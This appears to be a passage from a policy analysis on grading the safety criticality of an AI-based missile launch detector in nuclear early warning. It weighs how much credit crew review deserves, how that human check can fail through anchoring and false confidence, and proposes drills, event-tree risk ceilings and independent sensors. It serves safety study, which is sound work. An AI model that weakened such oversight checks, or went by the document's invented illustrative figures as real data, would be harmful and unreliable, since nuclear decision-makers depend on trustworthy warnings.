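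If the detector misses an attack but a radar catches it, the warning arrives late. On the 1985 timings, a president who had to wait for the radar would have between 7 and 18 minutes to decide, compared with 17 to 21 normally. This is a large loss of safety margin, which fits aviation's hazardous class and Level B. For a missile launched from a submarine, the president has at most three minutes even when everything works, so a late warning is as bad as a missed one and both stay at Level A.

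The crew also can't correct every wrong description. Radar can count missiles and trace their paths back to a launch site on land, but it can't identify which country's submarine fired them.

Silent loss is the easiest failure to reduce by engineering, since the detector can test itself and sound an alarm. The test must not use data that could pass for an attack, which is what the 1979 exercise used. Routine space launches are safer tests because the crew knows the detector should report them.

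The SIL column is the roughest because a SIL depends on how much risk is tolerable. Nobody has set that figure for attack warning, so the table simply puts the most serious failures at the top level. It allows one level of credit for an operator's response because one SIL is a factor of 10, the most HSE accepts for a response that has no SIL of its own.

The nuclear power and military columns each have the same entry in every row. Nuclear power rules grade the information as a whole, according to whether operators can manage without it. On the military scale, one death is catastrophic, so all five failures start in the top class. The lower military index also depends on the protective measures being able to "respond within any time-critical period", as the Department of Defense puts it, so a slow radar would not qualify.

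The detector's most severe failure determines its level, which is A without credit and B with it. Engineers will probably argue most about whether crews can reject false warnings, but even if crews can, the detector would stay at Level B because of the missed attack and the late warning. European regulators and the draft industry standard currently accept learned components only up to Level C, so this detector would exceed their limit even with generous credit.

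### Full credit because a person decides

The first argument for full credit is that judging warnings is the officer's main task. People can also catch failures that no designer foresaw, as crews did in June 1980 when they noticed the conflicting numbers. The first of five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) is that humans remain the most essential element of nuclear command and control. On this view, a detector that only informs people shouldn't need the same level as equipment that could launch a missile.

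But an officer may have the authority to reject a report without being able to recognise a false one. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that promises of human control create a false sense of security because they do not guarantee that the risk of accidental nuclear use is below any particular figure. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity about what "human-in-the-loop" and similar terms mean, so two countries could claim the same credit for very different checks.

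The crew's check may also be weakest during a crisis, when it matters most. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which participants worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI advice. They trusted the AI when it reinforced their views and dismissed it when it contradicted them. The workshop did not measure error rates, and its participants were not warning crews. But if crews behave similarly, they will be least likely to reject a false warning when they already expect an attack.

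Leaders may add little further checking. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI throughout the command system may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. A president who hears that a crew has confirmed an attack may not know that the crew's only evidence was the detector's screen.

### No credit because the outcome is catastrophic and time is short

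*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) questions the hope that faster processing by AI in early warning will give leaders more time. A detector that is highly accurate on average can still make a rare mistake, and nobody can predict which report will be wrong, so people have to verify each one. This is harder when the detector is opaque. If the detector saves one minute but its report takes two extra minutes to verify, leaders lose a minute. If the crew skips verification to save time, human review should earn no credit when the detector's level is assigned.

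The severity of the outcome is another reason to refuse credit. *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) proposes as a basic threshold that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences. Similarly, under the US Department of Defense's standard, no amount of training or warning can justify recording a hazard as eliminated. A flat refusal is also easy to apply and hard for a developer to argue around.

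Crews must verify a conventional detector's reports too, which weakens the argument about time. Only the extra time a learned detector requires counts against it, and Amoroso and colleagues give no measurement of that. A learned detector that rejected more false signals before they reached the crew might save time overall.

Refusing all credit also treats a warning centre with a separate radar like one without it, which removes a reason to pay for the radar. This makes little sense under aviation's own rules. The FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however carefully the equipment was developed. If a false report from the detector could lead to a nuclear strike by itself, Level A would not be enough, and the centre would need a second source of evidence anyway. Once the centre has that source, the crew's ability to use it deserves some credit.

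### Credit that the crew has to earn

A better rule is to start with no credit for the crew and allow one step down when the crew has separate evidence and has shown that it uses that evidence well. The size of the step determines how much the crew must show. Aviation's classes are a factor of 100 apart, so moving the false-warning row from Level A to Level B would require crews to accept fewer than one in 100 false warnings.

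At 95% confidence, that takes 299 drills with no mistakes, or 473 with one. The centre would also need a similar number of simulated attacks to show that crews do not reject every report. If ten crews each faced one convincing false report and one simulated attack a month, the centre would reach 299 of each in about two and a half years.

The conditions of the drills matter as much as their number. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends testing AI systems in conditions close to real use, for example with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also recommends simulating attacks on the AI to see how the system and its operators behave. Drills for a launch detector should include errors that the detector has actually made, because errors that an exercise planner invents may be easier to spot.

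This rule has its own problems. Ten crews repeating the same exercise do not provide 299 fully independent trials, and they know that no real war depends on the result. The results would probably be secret, so outsiders could not check them. A high score could also encourage the centre to keep counting the crew as a safeguard long after the crew's performance had declined.

Engineers must choose a level before development starts, because it determines how they work, but crews can't practise with a detector that doesn't exist yet. A mock-up that shows planned errors could give an early estimate. If the evidence is still missing, engineers should work to the level set without credit for the crew, because they can't easily add rigour later.

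These objections are reasons to keep the credit small, but the limited rule is still better than the other two. Full credit requires no evidence of the crew's performance, and refusing all credit would mean ignoring good evidence. Under the limited rule, the detector gets Level A until the drills are complete and Level B afterwards, provided that the radar alarm also works.

### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

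Saltini and Pan would follow civil nuclear regulation and set a limit on the final outcome instead of a level for each component. US regulators first estimated the risks of reactor accidents systematically in a 1975 study, and by 1986 they had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The regulators illustrate regulating by outcome with a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, which leaves the designer free to choose between a rip-cord and an automatic device.

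For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest that countries first agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use. They could then set a measurable limit, such as less than one accidental launch in 10,000,000 years. To check a system against the limit, analysts would draw an event tree that starts with an error, such as an AI reporting a threat that isn't there, and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. They would estimate the chance that each safeguard works, such as other systems correcting the data or operators checking the original source. They would then add the risks from all the starting events, and if the total exceeds the limit, the country would have to change the system.

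An example with invented numbers shows how strict the limit is. Suppose the detector gives one false warning a year. An automatic cross-check misses one in 100 of these, the crew accepts one in ten of those missed, and leaders act on one in 100 of those the crew accepts. The result is one accidental launch per 100,000 years, which is 100 times the limit. If the crew checks the report only on the detector's own screen, high dependence would raise the crew's acceptance rate from 10% to 55%, and the launch rate would be more than 500 times the limit.

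The approach is better than a commitment to keep humans in the loop because it applies to any technology and requires countries to say how well each check is supposed to work. But the proposed limit covers only accidental launches. A detector that never reported anything would satisfy it, so a country would also need a limit for missed attacks.

Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* applies similar methods to nuclear war and estimates the current risk at about 1% a year. At that rate, a child born today would be more likely than not to experience a nuclear war within 85 years. Hellman would accept a risk of about one in 100 million a year, which is comparable to the risk of an extinction-causing asteroid impact. The two figures differ by a factor of about a million, so even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 10 or 100 could be useful.

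Hellman also explains why reactor methods transfer poorly. A cooling pump either works or fails, but crises vary continuously in how dangerous they are, and many human factors affect the result. One answer is to study partial failures. Before the fatal Concorde crash in 2000, the aircraft's tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The first steps towards a crash were therefore common before any Concorde had crashed. A warning centre could similarly record how far each false warning gets before someone rejects it.

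The National Academies are less sure how useful an overall estimate of the risk of nuclear war is for policy (*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, 2023). Nuclear war is so rare that there is little direct evidence of its probability, and human intentions add more uncertainty. Analysts often have only expert opinion, which may be biased. The study predates Saltini and Pan's proposal, but its criticism applies to any limit of one in 10,000,000 years. No test could confirm such a rate, so the result would depend on the numbers that analysts put into the tree.

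Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They acknowledge that the methods don't handle human and organisational factors well, and that countries may find they cannot quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. They also want to keep several layers of protection that are unlikely to fail together.

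The National Academies see more value in comparing options than in estimating the overall risk. An event tree can show whether adding a second sensor would reduce the risk more than adding a third officer, even if it cannot prove that a warning centre meets the limit. Such comparisons are the best use of the method for grading a detector.

### Designs that would justify a lower level

The most useful design choice is to ensure crews can work without the detector. Saltini thinks AI is most beneficial in narrow tasks where other systems can take over if it fails. If crews did well in regular exercises with the detector switched off, that would support a lower criticality level for a missed attack, a late warning or silent loss, but not for a false warning.

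Protecting against false warnings and wrong descriptions requires a separate sensor path with its own communication lines and software. The team that builds the detector should also avoid using the radar's reports to label the training data. Otherwise the detector could learn to repeat the radar's mistakes, and the two would agree even when both were wrong.

Officers could also record their own judgment before they see the detector's advice. Amoroso and colleagues explain that people tend to anchor on advice, meaning their later conclusions stay closer to it than they otherwise would. To limit this, the screen could first show only where and when a signal appeared. The officer would examine the satellite and radar data and record a judgment before seeing whether the detector classed the signal as a missile.

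This design would also record what the officer thought before and after seeing the advice for every routine rocket launch and false signal, so the centre could track how often the detector changed a correct judgment. However, recording a judgment takes time. If it takes 30 seconds, the delay is acceptable for an intercontinental missile but perhaps not for one launched from a submarine. The case for this design comes from general research on anchoring, so a warning centre should test it before claiming credit for it.

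Longer decision times would help with any of these designs. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* reports that the Rome Declaration, which addresses AI and nuclear weapons, calls for longer decision times. The network cautions that how much the declaration matters depends on whether governments and companies turn its principles into practical safeguards.

Finally, someone has to review the level as reliance on the detector grows. The Department of Defense already requires programmes to track changes in a system's users, software, connections and missions throughout its life. If a known hazard proves worse than the programme thought, the responsible authority must formally accept the higher risk. Engineers should also reassess the control category of older software when it joins a larger group of systems.

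For the launch detector, the centre should decide in advance which changes would cancel the credit. Closing the radar or feeding its data into the detector would cancel it immediately. Retraining the detector would require new drills, because its errors might change. A gradual decline in the crews' checking could also cancel the credit. If crews accepted one false report in 100 in their first year and one in 20 three years later, they would no longer justify Level B, even if the detector had become more accurate.

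### Where the severity scales stop

The top classes start at one or two deaths, and the scales have no separate class for nuclear war. Levels A and 1 are therefore the highest available, but their limits may not be strict enough.

The FAA describes a catastrophic failure as tolerable if nobody expects it to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. If a warning centre ran for 50 years, or about 438,000 hours, and caused mistaken nuclear strikes at Level A's limit of 1e-9 per hour, the chance of a strike in that time would be about one in 2,300. Few people would accept that risk of nuclear war. Saltini and Pan's suggested ceiling is almost 90 times stricter than Level A's limit, and nearly 900 times stricter than the limit for entering SIL 4 in continuous operation.

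Scaling the limit by the number of deaths doesn't solve the problem, because no engineer could use the result to choose a design or a test. If one failure in a billion hours is tolerable for an airliner with 200 people, the limit for a war that killed 100 million would be 500,000 times lower. That is about one war in 57 billion years, or four times the age of the universe.

A single top class also hides a difference between the two main failures. A false warning can start a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. When the detector misses an attack, the missiles are already on their way, and the country loses the chance to protect people and forces or to respond. Deterrence could also weaken if an enemy learned that the detector might miss an attack. Both failures are catastrophic, but a country might reasonably set a stricter limit for one, and it should make that choice openly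 when it sets the detector's sensitivity.

The US military could add a class, because its standard allows alternative definitions and matrices with formal approval. The Department of the Air Force used this flexibility in May 2026, when the local rules for one engineering and test complex began to treat "Serious" software risks as "High". A class for nuclear war would work best as a set of design requirements, because an assessor can verify those but can't verify a rate of one failure in billions of years. The class could require two physically different sensors, a separate route for the original data and a crew that has passed both kinds of drill.

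### Could a high level keep out a better detector?

A strict level could leave crews with worse equipment. Suppose the present detector misses one launch in 20 and gives one false warning a year, while a learned detector misses one in 100 and gives one false warning every ten years. If the rules require Level A and the learned detector cannot meet it, crews must keep using the present one. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if people understand its risks. An assessor should therefore compare the new detector with what crews have now, as well as with an ideal.

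These figures make the comparison look easier than it is. The learned detector's results would come mostly from tests, while crews have seen how the old one fails in service. An enemy could look for conditions in which the new detector does badly. If its reliability made crews ten times as likely to accept a false warning, its advantage on false warnings would disappear.

The safest way to gain experience with the learned detector is to run it beside the old one without showing its reports to the crew. It would process real signals for several years, and engineers could compare the two detectors without affecting an attack assessment. The centre would then have to decide how to combine them.

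| Arrangement | Launches missed | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector alone | 1 in 20 | 1 a year |
| Learned detector alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 years |
| Either can raise an alarm | 1 in 2,000 | 1.1 a year |
| Both must agree | About 1 in 17 | Almost none |

The last two rows assume that the detectors fail independently. Both would probably use the same satellites, so the real benefit of combining them would be smaller. Letting either detector raise an alarm greatly reduces missed attacks and adds few false warnings, but the crew still has to reject about one a year. Requiring both to agree almost eliminates false warnings but misses more attacks than the old detector does alone.

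Keeping the old detector in service also affects the level the learned detector needs. If the old detector can still raise the alarm by itself, a launch that the learned detector misses leaves the crew no worse off than today. Missed attacks and late warnings then no longer require Level B for the learned detector. It could still report a false attack or make a false report from the old detector more convincing, and the level required for those failures still depends on the crew.

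If a government wants to field a better detector before the evidence is complete, it should keep the high level and grant an open exception. Under the US military standard's procedure for unfinished work, the detector would stay at index 1, and a senior authority would have to accept a High risk with the users' agreement. Lowering the index by relying on an untested crew would also put the detector into service, but without requiring anyone to formally accept the risk.
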